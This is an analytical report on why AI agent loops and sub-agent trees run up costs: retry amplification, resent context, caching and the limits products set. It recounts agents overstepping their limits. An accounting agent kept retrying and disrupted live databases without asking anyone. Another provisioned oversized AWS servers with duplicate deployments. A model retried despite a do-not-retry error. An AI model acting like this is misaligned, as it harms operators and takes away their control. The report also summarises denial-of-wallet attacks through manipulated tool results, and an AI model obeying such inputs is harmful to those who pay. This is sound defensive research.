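Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce limits on the whole repeated path and warn developers at build time about cycles that no limit covers. These warnings would catch a missing outer limit before the agent ran, whereas with optional settings on each agent, developers must find every path themselves.

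### How retries multiply between layers

Retries can multiply even when every layer limits them. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), gives the standard example. A web page sends a request to a frontend server, the frontend passes it to a backend server, and the backend queries a database. Each of the three layers above the database can retry a failed request up to three times, making up to four attempts in total.

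Suppose the web page, the frontend and the backend each try a failing request up to four times. If the database is overloaded and rejects every query, the backend queries it four times before reporting a failure. The frontend calls the backend up to four times, which makes 16 queries. The web page calls the frontend up to four times, so one click can send 64 queries to the overloaded database.

That is the worst case. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give a formula for the average when each attempt fails with probability p. With up to a attempts at each of L layers:

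```
worst case:             a^L
upper bound on average: ((1 - p^a) / (1 - p))^L

a = 4, L = 3:   p = 0.3  ->   2.85 times the normal load
                p = 0.5  ->   6.59 times
                p near 1 ->  64 times
```

Occasional failures therefore cause little extra load, while an outage can bring the extra load close to its maximum. The formula keeps p fixed, but in practice the extra load can raise p. In Google's example, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later along with the next 10,100, so it then rejects 200, then 300, and so on. The problem may continue even after new requests fall below 10,000 a second, because the server is still using resources to reject retries.

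An agent can add more layers of retries. LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) records an option to retry failed model calls, added in November 2025. It also records a time limit for each step in a graph, added in May 2026, and a step that times out goes to a separate retry policy. On top of these, the model may make the same tool call again, and a parent agent may restart the whole agent.

The model can retry a tool call without limit unless the scaffold limits its turns. If two layers of code below the model each make up to four attempts, one tool call can send 16 requests to the outside service. If the model makes the same call on 50 turns, it can send 800 requests, but the turn counter will show only 50 turns.

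The word "retry" can make these totals ambiguous. Google counts three retries as four attempts, including the original. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for agents that run on small models, sets the default maximum at three retries, but its published algorithm stops after three attempts in total. Over three layers, Google's count gives 64 attempts and EffGen's algorithm gives 27.

### Waiting longer, and at random

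The usual way to reduce the load from retries is exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, then four. This gives an overloaded service time to recover, but it doesn't help enough if many clients fail at the same moment and follow the same schedule, because they all retry together. Adding a random delay to each wait, called jitter, spreads the retries out. Google advises developers to use both backoff and jitter.

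Agents that share a model provider can easily end up sending requests at the same time. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run language models, includes a simulation in which 100 agents switch at once to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Even if the 100 requests were perfectly spaced, the provider would need more than six minutes to accept them all. If every waiting agent retries once a second, the provider receives nearly 100 requests a second at first but can accept only one every four seconds.

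Developers often leave these precautions out. Mehan and Saluja examined 113 retry settings in 23 popular Python projects and found that 35 (31.0%) retried with no delay and only one used a random delay. Of the 73 settings that stated a number of retries, 32 allowed more than five. The projects were general web services, and three of them supplied 44% of the settings, so the shares may not hold for agents.

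Retries can do harm even with backoff and jitter. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services in which three failed 60% of their requests. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With three retries, exponential backoff and jitter, 41.5% did, because retries took places in the queue from new requests. Peak load rose by 34%, not the tenfold that the formula predicted, because full queues rejected the excess. A policy that cut retries when failures rose brought the success rate back to 54.9%. It is related to the run-wide budgets and circuit breakers that can stop a whole agent.

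Backoff doesn't effectively limit retries either. If the wait starts at one second and doubles without limit, a program makes only 16 retries in the first day. But many programs cap the wait so that they don't sleep for hours after the service recovers. With a cap of 30 seconds, as in EffGen's default settings, an unlimited loop would make about 2,900 retries a day. EffGen avoids this because it also limits the number of attempts.

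Waiting before a retry doesn't help when the error is permanent. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, gives the example of a missing file, where another attempt spends money without giving the model new information. EffGen's algorithm returns such errors immediately. Google recommends separate codes for permanent errors and for overload, so that clients don't retry when they shouldn't.

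The IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* recommends letting only one or two layers retry. In an agent, the model is one of those layers, which is a reason to turn off most of the retries in the code below it. Any code that still retries can be written to stop when it gets an error that means "do not retry", but the model receives that error as text in its context and may retry anyway, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in Chen and colleagues' test.

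## How the cost of a loop grows

A loop of 200 model calls usually costs well over twice as much as a loop of 100, because the scaffold resends the history with each call and the provider charges for it again. In a loop of 100 calls, the operator pays for the first tool result 99 times.

### What it costs to resend the history

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. Suppose the starting prompt (the instructions, the list of tools and the task) has P tokens, and each tool result adds T tokens. The first call sends P tokens, the next sends P + T, the one after that P + 2T, and call number n sends P + (n − 1)T. Over N calls this adds up to:

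```
total input = N × P  +  (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (N − 1)) × T
            = N × P  +  (N(N − 1) / 2) × T
```

The P term grows in proportion to the number of calls, while the T term grows roughly with the square of that number, because each call adds a result and resends all the earlier ones.

Suppose an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt, each call adds a 2,000-token result, and every call resends the prompt and all earlier results. Over 100 calls, the input totals 10.9 million tokens: 1 million from the prompt and 4,950 × 2,000 = 9.9 million from the results. Over 200 calls, it totals 41.8 million, with 2 million from the prompt and 19,900 × 2,000 = 39.8 million from the results. Doubling the calls therefore multiplies the input by about 3.8. The prompt makes up most of the input in runs shorter than 11 calls, and the two parts are equal at 11.

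Real results vary in size, and a large one adds more tokens if it arrives early. A 50,000-token log file that the agent reads on its first call adds 4.95 million tokens to a loop of 100 calls. The same file adds 50,000 tokens if the agent reads it on call 99.

Zhang and colleagues also measured this build-up directly. They gave a model a short search task that took four calls, and added 400 useless tokens to some or all of the search results. Padding only the first result made each of the next three calls 404 to 407 tokens longer than in an ordinary session. Padding every result made them 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens longer. Only a few sessions had usable token counts, but the figures almost exactly match the formula's predictions.

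The formula leaves out the model's replies. The provider charges for each reply as output, usually at a higher rate than input, and the scaffold then adds the reply to the context, so it is charged again as input on every later call. A model that reasons at length before each tool call can therefore cost much more than the formula gives.

### How caching lowers the price

Providers reduce the cost of resending by caching. The provider stores the work it has done on the beginning of a context and charges less for that part if the next call begins with exactly the same text. This suits agent loops because each call repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end.

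The table continues the example at $3 per million input tokens, the price listed for Claude Sonnet 4 in *Common Agent Failure Modes*, AgentWiki's online catalogue of agent faults. The last column assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that each call reads all of the previous call from the cache.

| Calls | Input of the last call | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
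|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | $0.57 | $0.13 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2.95 million | $8.85 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million | $32.70 | $3.83 |
| 200 | 408,000 | 41.8 million | $125.40 | $13.64 |
| 400 | 808,000 | 163.6 million | $490.80 | $51.26 |

Caching cuts the cost of the long loops to about a ninth, but that cost still grows much faster than the number of calls. Doubling the calls from 200 to 400 multiplies the cached cost by 3.8.

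The saving can be much smaller than this. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran a Mistral model on 24 tasks twice, under two spending rules. The first time a task ran, the cache supplied only 14% to 15% of the input, which would cut the bill by about 13% at a 90% discount. Under one of the rules, the share reached 42.7% when its run came second, perhaps because the earlier run had left matching text in the cache. An operator who budgets for the best case could be off by several times.

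### Why growth slows when the context is full

The total can't keep growing with the square of the number of calls, because every model has a maximum context. Suppose the scaffold holds the context to 200,000 tokens by dropping the oldest text. The context in the example reaches that size on call 96. Every later call sends about 200,000 tokens, so the total grows linearly. After 1,000 calls, the loop has processed about 191 million tokens. Without the limit, the formula gives just over 1 billion, and the last call would need 2 million tokens of context, about twice what current models accept.

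AutoGPT's loops in 2023 were cheap partly for this reason. At Xiao's price of $0.288 for a full 8,000-token step, 200 steps would cost at most $57.60. Input tokens then cost ten times as much as in the table, but a call today can carry more than a hundred times as many tokens.

Dropping old text interferes with caching. If the scaffold removes a little from the beginning of the history before every call, the context no longer starts with the same text as the previous call, and the provider charges full price for most of it. In the example, a 200,000-token call costs $0.60 this way, compared with about $0.07 if the cache still works. It is cheaper to shorten the history a lot at once, for instance by replacing it with a summary, and then let it grow again. If each summary cut the example's history from 200,000 tokens to 50,000, an average call would send about 125,000.

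Summarising can itself trap a sub-agent in a loop. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one reply explains that the tool summarises when the context reaches a certain percentage of the model's maximum. A sub-agent that runs on a model with a smaller maximum reaches that point sooner, and the tool can't shorten some parts of the context, such as a project's standing instructions. If those parts fill most of the space, the sub-agent may have to summarise after every small tool call and make no progress. Another user in the thread reported a similar endless search that used over 100 million tokens before they stopped it by hand. The loop in the uncapped example needs only 312 calls to pass 100 million tokens.

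A summary can also leave out what the agent needs to know. *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, from the same forum, describes an agent that repeatedly requested the same 60 lines of a file, starting immediately after the tool summarised the session. Each repeat used thousands of tokens. The timing fits Gumaan's finding that exact repeats became more common when the scaffold deleted a failed attempt, although one user's report can't show that the summary caused the loop.

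### Loops that an outsider provokes

Anyone who can influence P, T or N can raise the bill. In a denial-of-wallet attack, an outsider makes a victim's system use services the victim must pay for. Researchers first defined the term for serverless computing, where customers pay a cloud provider for each request it handles.

Zhang and colleagues applied it to agents. They assume an attacker controls the results of one outside service the agent already uses, such as a document search. The attacker can't see the victim's passwords, change the user's task or run code on the victim's computer. But the attacker can make the service return long results, which raises T, and include hints that more material remains, which raises N. Each result can look plausible and pass a format check. Some variants began with small results and enlarged them later, or led the model to write long replies, since output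 costs more than input.

The researchers ran 243 sessions across six model families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. They divided each session's total input by the input of its first call. The largest ratio was 14,293, which sounds worse than it is because a short first call can greatly inflate the ratio. The 100-call example above has a ratio of 1,090. With a starting prompt of 100 tokens instead of 10,000, it would have passed 1,090 on the eleventh call, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

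The dollar amounts were small. The 69 attack sessions that the researchers could price cost $0.82 on average and $3.404 at most. The most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025, but the ordinary sessions had a different task, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. At the average price, an attacker would need about 61,000 sessions to cost a victim $50,000.

The experiments don't show how high a bill could go, because the live tests capped turns and spending, and the 243 sessions averaged only about six turns. Longer sessions tended to have higher ratios, with a correlation of 0.79 across combinations of model and attack. Llama 3.3 ended every session of the simplest attack within two turns, with an average ratio of 22.6. An attack that started with small, ordinary-looking results kept the same model going for longer, and the ratio reached 385.7. Stopping early protected the model's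 operator, but it depended on the model's behaviour and varied a lot between runs.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the cost came from keeping old results by running 12 tasks under three policies with two providers. One policy kept every result in full, another deleted earlier results, and the third replaced them with short summaries generated by an ordinary program rather than a model. On tasks where the results repeated the important facts, keeping everything cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than the alternatives. On tasks where the agent needed facts from earlier results, it succeeded 2 times out of 12 with each provider when those results were deleted, and 10 and 11 times when they were summarized. The extra cost is modest because the sessions were short. In a loop of hundreds of calls, resent results make up nearly all of the input, so the difference should be much larger.

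Zhang and colleagues cite other measurements, which vary widely. One attack through chains of tool calls increased the model's output up to 658 times, and another, which used tools that refer back to one another, increased token use up to 142 times. *Clawdrain* tested a malicious add-on in a realistic installation of the agent program OpenClaw and found an increase of six to seven times. This was by far the smallest increase, and it came from the most realistic setting. The studies measure different quantities, so their results can't be used to rank the attacks.

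Security organisations now include such attacks in their standard lists. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has an entry called *Agentic Resource Consumption*. It covers inputs that push an agent into needless or expensive tool calls, and "self-delegation loops", in which the attacker gets the agent to keep giving itself more tasks. The entry requires an adversary, so it does not cover loops that start by accident. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, uses the broader category of "unbounded consumption". Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows* reports that OWASP ranks this category sixth among the ten main risks for language-model software in 2026. The article also describes five patterns of excess cost from Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint, including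 denial of wallet and runaway loops.

Many of the largest AI bills involve neither a loop nor a tricked agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thieves who use stolen credentials to run models at the owner's expense, with bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month for Amazon's cloud service received a $14,000 bill for one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude. A spending limit would help with both runaway loops and stolen credentials, but a better stopping rule in the agent's loop would not have helped the agency.

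### The accounting agent

In September 2026, a runaway loop that no attacker had caused was in the news. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), which draws on the Google security consultancy's own investigations. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported it for the security news site Help Net Security, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it in more detail.

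A global financial company assigned an agent to resolve irregularities in its accounts and let it read and change its billing databases. The agent's formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted null value (null is the marker databases use for "no data"). The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. Because it could change the databases, its attempts also disrupted live business transactions.

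A single record that no retry could repair was enough to start the runaway, but the figures don't look like those of a simple loop. They work out to about $3.33 per call and more than four calls a second. At $3 per million tokens, $3.33 would buy 1.1 million input tokens, more than most models can accept. An agent that waits for each reply before making its next call could hardly make four calls a second with contexts of substantial length. If each call took ten seconds, about 42 would have had to run at the same time.

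So the agent probably ran many calls in parallel, used a very expensive model, or paid for something besides model calls. Churchill describes the calls only as "high-cost API calls", a term that covers any request to another program, including a paid database or data service. Which explanation is right matters for prevention, because a cap on model turns doesn't limit the paid requests within each turn.

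The company is anonymous, and no invoice or log is public. Mandiant's account is still better evidence than most stories of runaway bills, because Mandiant investigates incidents professionally and describes the cause specifically.

### A bill for servers instead of tokens

An agent can also spend a lot of money with very few tokens if it can rent equipment. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account of such a case from the side of DN42, a network where hobbyists practise with the technology that runs the backbone of the internet. On 9 May 2026, an agent opened a request on the project's website, introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" and asked to be connected so that it could index the network. It said its deadline was the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

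According to InfoQ, the agent's operator had given it full access to AWS. The agent decided that it needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, and load balancers to distribute traffic between them. It planned to scan the DN42 network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failure. Most of DN42 runs on small rented servers, and members of the community estimated that one costing $5 a month could have done the scan.

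The oversized plan was a single bad decision, and the agent made it worse by repeatedly applying its template, a file from which AWS creates a whole set of servers and other equipment. AWS created duplicates as a result. The operator found out about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, writes that the agent redeployed the template whenever it hit an error, and that these duplicates made up most of the bill. This is plausible and agrees with InfoQ's account of the duplicates. But Cross wrongly identifies Lan Tian, a DN42 member who wrote about somebody else's agent, as the agent's operator, so the article's other details need some caution. DN42's members may also have added to the cost. Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic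 and on trying "LLM tarpits", traps that feed a bot endless worthless text.

Creating servers from a template in this way was not idempotent, because each repeat added more equipment. The cost of such a loop can grow with the square of the number of attempts, even if the agent doesn't resend any history. Suppose one set of servers costs $10 an hour and the agent adds another set every hour. After 24 hours, the operator has paid for 1 + 2 + ... + 24 = 300 hours of use, or $3,000, compared with $240 for a single set. Rented servers also keep running after the agent stops, so the charges for the duplicates continue until somebody finds and deletes them.

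The operator learned of the problem from a card charge because AWS's billing figures can lag behind actual use by up to 24 hours. Its budget alerts use the same figures, so they would also have been late. InfoQ notes that AWS records the creation of a server within minutes, and an alert on those records could have revealed the duplicates while there were still few.

### The $47,000 loop

Writers on agent costs often repeat a story about a much larger bill. In Hall's *How to stop an AI agent from burning $47,000 in a loop*, four agents gather and summarise market data. Two of them get stuck sending each other requests for clarification and verification for eleven days, until somebody opens an invoice for $47,000. Hall doesn't name the company or give a source, and uses the story to introduce Faramesh, a spending-control tool that Hall works on.

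PulseAugur's *AI agents cost $47K in runaway loop; observability failed*, a machine-written summary of another retelling, dates the loop to November 2025. It describes two agents looping for eleven days, whereas the article it summarises begins with four agents running for eleven days.

The story appears to start with a company called GetOnStack, the source named in ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), an entry in a collection of case studies. It says the agents cost $127 a week at first, and the bill reached $47,000 over four weeks because of a conversation loop that nobody noticed for eleven days. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* reposts what looks like the same account in the first person. There, the bill for four agents rose from $127 in week one to $18,400 in week four, and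 the total was $47,000 by the time the team shut the system down.

The retellings therefore present the bills for four weeks as the cost of an eleven-day loop. The weekly figures also fit the loop badly. If weeks one and four cost $18,527 together, weeks two and three must have cost $28,473. If the bill never fell from one week to the next, week two cost at least $10,073. But an eleven-day loop that ended with the shutdown in week four would have started in the second half of week two at the earliest, and more likely in week three. Some of the money probably went on something other than the loop, or one of the figures is wrong.

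Two agents that take turns could conceivably reach the $47,000 total. At $3 per million tokens, that pays for 15.7 billion tokens. If the agents made one call every ten seconds for eleven days, they would make about 95,000 calls, at an average of 165,000 tokens each. This would require long contexts and little saving from caching, but a scaffold that never shortened its history could reach that average. The total is harder to reconcile with Hall's version, in which the agents exchanged messages "thousands of times". If that means fewer than 10,000 calls, they would have to cost an average of more than $4.70 each.

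The $47,000 figure remains unverified. Nobody has published an invoice or a log of the conversation, and the many articles that repeat the figure add no evidence. The only apparent witness, GetOnStack, has a commercial interest, since ZenML reports that the company was building a platform to solve this kind of problem. Loops between agents certainly occur, but the whole nine-day exchange that Shapira and colleagues set up used less than half the tokens that an average call in the $47,000 loop would need.

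### The sub-agent that kept installing packages

Another common story is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In it, a sub-agent ran "npm install", which downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs, more than 300 times in 4.6 hours and used 27 million tokens. AgentWiki lists this as a real incident and credits issue 15909 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. That would make it one user's report at most, and the details can't be verified from AgentWiki.

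AgentWiki also reports a context of 128,000 tokens on each repeat, but 300 calls of that size would use 38 million tokens, not 27 million. Both figures could be right if 128,000 was the maximum rather than the average. For example, a context that started at 10,000 tokens, grew steadily for about 190 calls and then stayed full would use roughly 27 million tokens over 300 calls. The reported time is also plausible, at 55 seconds per installation.

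Even if the story is accurate, the 27 million input tokens would have cost only $81 before caching, at AgentWiki's price for Claude Sonnet 4. The sub-agent was a single chain, and a tree of agents would have multiplied the number of loops as well as their length.

AgentWiki cites a blog post for a similar story about a LangGraph agent that ran for 2,847 iterations and spent over $400 on a $5 task. LangGraph's default limit would normally have stopped the agent early, so if the story is true, somebody had probably raised the limit or put the agent inside an outer loop.

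## How sub-agents that start sub-agents multiply

An agent starts a sub-agent with an ordinary tool call that describes a task. The scaffold runs a new agent loop on that description and returns the sub-agent's last message as the result. If the sub-agent has the same tool, it can start sub-agents too, and each of them can repeat a bad decision to delegate. In March 2026 Willison listed seven coding tools with documentation on sub-agents, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor.

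### Why agents delegate

The main reason to use a sub-agent is to keep the main agent's context small. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation page *Create custom subagents* recommends one when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or files that the agent won't need again. The sub-agent reads them in its own context and returns a summary. OpenAI gives the same reason for Codex and adds that a long session can become less reliable as irrelevant detail fills the context.

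Delegation can also save money, because the scaffold resends everything in the context on each call. In the earlier example of a 100-call loop, a 50,000-token log file that the agent read on its first call added 4.95 million input tokens. Suppose a sub-agent with a 10,000-token prompt reads the file instead, finishes in ten calls and returns a 500-token summary. The scaffold then resends the log nine times instead of 99. This adds about 600,000 input tokens in total: 450,000 for the log, 100,000 for the sub-agent's prompt and 50,000 for the summary in the main agent's context.

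A large number of agents, like a long loop, is not by itself a sign of a runaway. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the developer Jarred Sumner translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language into another using hundreds of agents in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. Eleven days after the first change, they had produced about 750,000 lines of code that passed 99.8% of the existing tests.

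Some work doesn't divide well among sub-agents. A new sub-agent usually starts without the conversation so far and has to gather the background again. OpenAI advises developers to prefer one agent when each step depends on the one before, or when the task is small enough for one short run.

### When an agent passes on its whole task

Agents have often misjudged how much to delegate. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic's engineers wrote that early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. They added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent and three to ten tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten sub-agents only for complex research. Only the lead agent delegated, so it could start too many sub-agents, but they couldn't start their own. Because the rules were only instructions in the prompt, the model could still exceed them.

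A worse failure is possible when sub-agents can also delegate. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes an agent that gives its entire task to a sub-agent in an identical prompt. The sub-agent does the same, creating an endless chain of agents that never do any work.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why some tests fail and fix them. The agent expects a lot of output, so it starts a sub-agent and passes on the request word for word. The sub-agent has the same tools and the same request, so it will probably delegate too. If this continues, each agent waits for an answer from the next, and none runs the tests.

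No tool call fails in such a chain, so the models get no error that might lead them to act differently. A turn limit doesn't help, because each agent needs only one turn to pass the task on. The sub-agent's fresh context may make things worse, because nothing in it shows that another agent has already passed the task on. Similarly, Gumaan's models repeated themselves more often after the scaffold deleted a failed attempt.

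Standing instructions can have the same effect. Many projects keep a file of instructions for agents, and Claude Code loads it into the main conversation and most sub-agents. If the file tells the agent to use a sub-agent for each part of a job, those sub-agents receive that instruction too. OpenAI's *Subagents* warned Codex users in June 2026 that deeper nesting "can turn broad delegation instructions into repeated fan-out" (fan-out is the number of sub-agents that one agent starts). Claude Code doesn't load the file into its built-in search and planning agents, and developers can also leave it out of agents they define.

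No one knows how often agents delegate their whole task to a sub-agent. Ehrlich and Blackman present such delegation as a hazard, but they saw no runaway delegation in their own tests.

### Counting the agents in a tree

The size of a tree depends on its fan-out and its nesting depth, which is the number of layers of sub-agents below the first agent. If every agent starts b sub-agents, the first layer has b agents, the second has b × b, and so on down to layer d:

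```
descendants = b + b^2 + b^3 + ... + b^d

b = 5, d = 5:   5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905
```

| Sub-agents per agent | 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 62 |
| 3 | 3 | 39 | 363 |
| 5 | 5 | 155 | 3,905 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,110 | 111,110 |

Most of the agents are in the bottom layer. If each agent starts five sub-agents, five layers contain 3,905 descendants. The bottom layer holds 80% of them, and removing it leaves 780. Depth matters much less when each agent passes the whole task to one copy, because each layer then adds only one agent.

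Suppose each of the 3,906 agents in the full tree, including the first, runs the 50-call loop from the earlier cost table. One loop costs $1.18 with caching and $8.85 without. The whole tree would cost about $4,600 with caching and $34,600 without, even though no agent makes more than 50 calls.

### The reproduction number

Real agents don't all start the same number of sub-agents, and many start none. A more useful figure is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of sub-agents each agent starts. Epidemiologists use the same idea for the average number of people each infected person infects.

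If R is below one, the expected size of the tree follows from a short argument. The first agent counts as one, and it starts R sub-agents on average. Each of these is the top of a smaller tree that grows by the same rule, so it has the same expected size as the whole tree. If T is the expected total:

```
T = 1 + R × T
T = 1 / (1 - R)

R = 0.5   ->     2 agents
R = 0.9   ->    10 agents
R = 0.99  ->   100 agents
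```

A small increase in R adds far more agents when R is close to one than when it is low. An instruction that encourages delegation might raise R from 0.9 to 0.99, and the average run would then use ten times as many agents. When R is above one, each layer is larger than the last on average, and the tree can grow without end.

The number of agents also varies widely between runs. Suppose each agent starts two sub-agents with probability 0.45 and none otherwise, so R is 0.9. In 55% of runs, the first agent works alone. The average is still 10 agents per run because a few runs are very large, and the standard deviation is about 31.

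Testing can easily miss that a system can produce a tree that grows without end. If each agent has a 0.51 probability of starting two sub-agents and otherwise starts none, R is 1.02, but 96% of the trees still die out because some early agents happen not to delegate. A developer who ran this system ten times would have a 67% chance of seeing every run finish.

R is also easy to measure wrongly. A finished tree of n agents has n − 1 sub-agents, so dividing sub-agents by agents always gives a figure below one, however fast the tree grew. For the 3,906-agent tree, the result is 0.9997. If a depth limit prevents agents in the bottom layer from starting sub-agents, it makes sense to leave them out of the divisor. The other 781 agents started 3,905 sub-agents, which gives the true figure of five.

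The formula assumes that R is the same in every layer and that agents decide independently, but neither is quite true. In ordinary delegation, each sub-agent gets a smaller task than its parent and has less reason to divide it, so R should fall from layer to layer until the tree stops growing. R doesn't fall when agents pass on the whole task. The agents in one tree also share a model and often instructions, so whatever leads one to delegate too much probably affects the others. A low average R over many ordinary tasks therefore doesn't rule out an R above one on an unusual task.

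### Sub-agents that a script starts

An agent that starts sub-agents through tool calls can start only a few at once, because providers limit how many calls a model can make in one reply. A script doesn't have this limit. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) describes a system in which the main agent writes a program that starts sub-agents and runs them in parallel. In the paper's example, a document has 1,772 labelled entries spread over 536,000 tokens, and the program can start one sub-agent per entry.

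The system scored 81.36% with GPT-5 and 89.77% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 199 questions from Oolong, a benchmark that requires a model to combine information from throughout a long document. Published results with GPT-5 were 71.75% for a Codex-style coding agent and 64.38% for a recursive language model, which calls other models on parts of the document but gives them no tools.

The gain over the coding agent is probably real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.2 to 14.8 percentage points. But Lumer and colleagues compared whole systems, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of letting sub-agents start more sub-agents. They also didn't measure exactly how many tokens the GPT-5 version used, so it's unclear how much compute the gain required.

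Every sub-agent in this system can write its own script. By default, sub-agents can be nested three layers deep, with no cap on how many each script can start. If a faulty script gave each sub-agent the whole 1,772-entry document, and each started another sub-agent for every entry, the default limit would allow about 5.6 billion agents. The computer or the model provider would stop this long before then. In normal use, a sub-agent gets only its own entry and some related text, so it rarely has much to divide.

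Claude Code's "dynamic workflows", which Sumner used for Bun, work in a similar way. Claude writes a script, and a separate program runs it and starts the sub-agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a cap of 1,000 agents per run, intended to prevent runaway loops. Using one agent per entry for the 1,772-entry document would exceed this cap, but a script could give each agent two entries and need only 886 agents.

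### What current products limit

The limits differ widely between products. The table gives the defaults from the companies' documentation, including OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. "Not listed" means only that the documentation doesn't mention that limit.

| Product | Date of documentation | Layers of sub-agents | Sub-agents at one time | Total sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
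| Claude Code | November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session | No limit |
| Claude Code workflows | October 2026 | Not listed | 16 per run | 1,000 per run |
| Codex | June 2026 | 1 | 6 | Not listed |
| Codex | September 2026 | Not listed | Chosen by Codex | Not listed |
| OpenAI Responses API | November 2026 | No limit | 3 in the whole tree | No limit |
| OpenAI Agents API | October 2026 | Not listed | 6 | Not listed |
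| OpenClaw | October 2026 | 5 | 5 per agent | Not listed |

A depth limit reliably ends a chain of agents that each pass on the whole task. At Claude Code's limit, the scaffold withholds the tool for starting sub-agents, so the agent has to do the work itself. If R is 0.99, a limit of three layers cuts the expected tree from 100 agents to about four. A depth limit does much less to contain wide trees, as the 5.6 billion figure shows.

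A depth limit also doesn't stop one agent from starting sub-agents repeatedly. The June version of Codex allowed only one layer of sub-agents, but it had an experimental tool that started one for each row of a spreadsheet. With 5,000 rows, six sub-agents at a time and the default limit of 30 minutes each, a job could run for more than 17 days.

A limit on how many sub-agents run at once controls the rate of spending but not the total. Claude Code's limit is 20. If each sub-agent took five minutes, a session could run 240 an hour, or 5,760 a day. Some chains would never reach such a limit. The OpenAI Responses API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own programs, counts only active sub-agents. If each agent ended its turn as soon as it had passed the task on, only one or two would be active at any moment, and none of the sub-agent limits in the table would stop the chain,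 however long it became. OpenAI's newer Agents API has a similar setting, with a default of six sub-agents, not counting the main agent.

It also matters which agents share a limit. The Responses API applies its limit of three to the whole tree. OpenClaw allows each agent five active sub-agents, so the number allowed grows with the tree. With five layers, all 3,905 descendants in the calculation above can be active at the same time. The total started can be higher, because an agent can start another sub-agent whenever one finishes. A second setting limits each agent to eight sub-agents that are actually running, but by default it should never take effect, because the limit of five is lower. OpenClaw's sample configuration allows only two layers, which reduces the 3,905 to 30.

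Sharing one limit across a tree can also stop the whole tree if new sub-agents have to wait for a free place. Suppose 20 agents fill all 20 places, and each asks for a sub-agent and waits for its answer. None of them can finish, so no place ever becomes free. Claude Code avoids this by immediately returning an error when the limit is reached and telling Claude not to retry. Claude could still retry, but the request would fail until another sub-agent finished.

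A cap on the total number of agents prevents the growth that limits on depth and concurrency still allow, as long as it covers everything the user is paying for. Claude Code's cap of 1,000 agents applies to one workflow run, but a single request can lead to several runs in a row, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to check the change. Claude Code can also restart an agent up to five times if its output stops arriving. If restarts don't count towards the cap, 1,000 agents could mean 6,000 attempts. A cap on agents also doesn't limit how many tokens each agent uses, which is a reason to set a token budget for the whole tree.

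When Claude resumes a finished sub-agent, Claude Code doesn't check its limit of 20 running sub-agents, so the number running can exceed 20. Claude can also resume a sub-agent that stopped at its turn limit, so the limit on each run doesn't cap the sub-agent's total turns. A user can also start a copy of the current conversation as a sub-agent, even when 20 sub-agents are already running.

The largest exception is a setting called ultracode, which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task. It turns off the limit of 20, the warning that a workflow has grown large and, in one permission mode, the request to approve the first workflow. Anthropic explains that users who turn the setting on have already agreed to large runs. That is a reasonable basis for dropping the warning, which normally appears when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or seems likely to use over 1.5 million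 tokens. It is a weaker reason to lift the limit of 20, because agreeing to a large run doesn't mean agreeing to an endless one, and Claude is likely to start the most agents in this mode. The cap of 1,000 agents per workflow still applies.

### How the defaults changed during 2026

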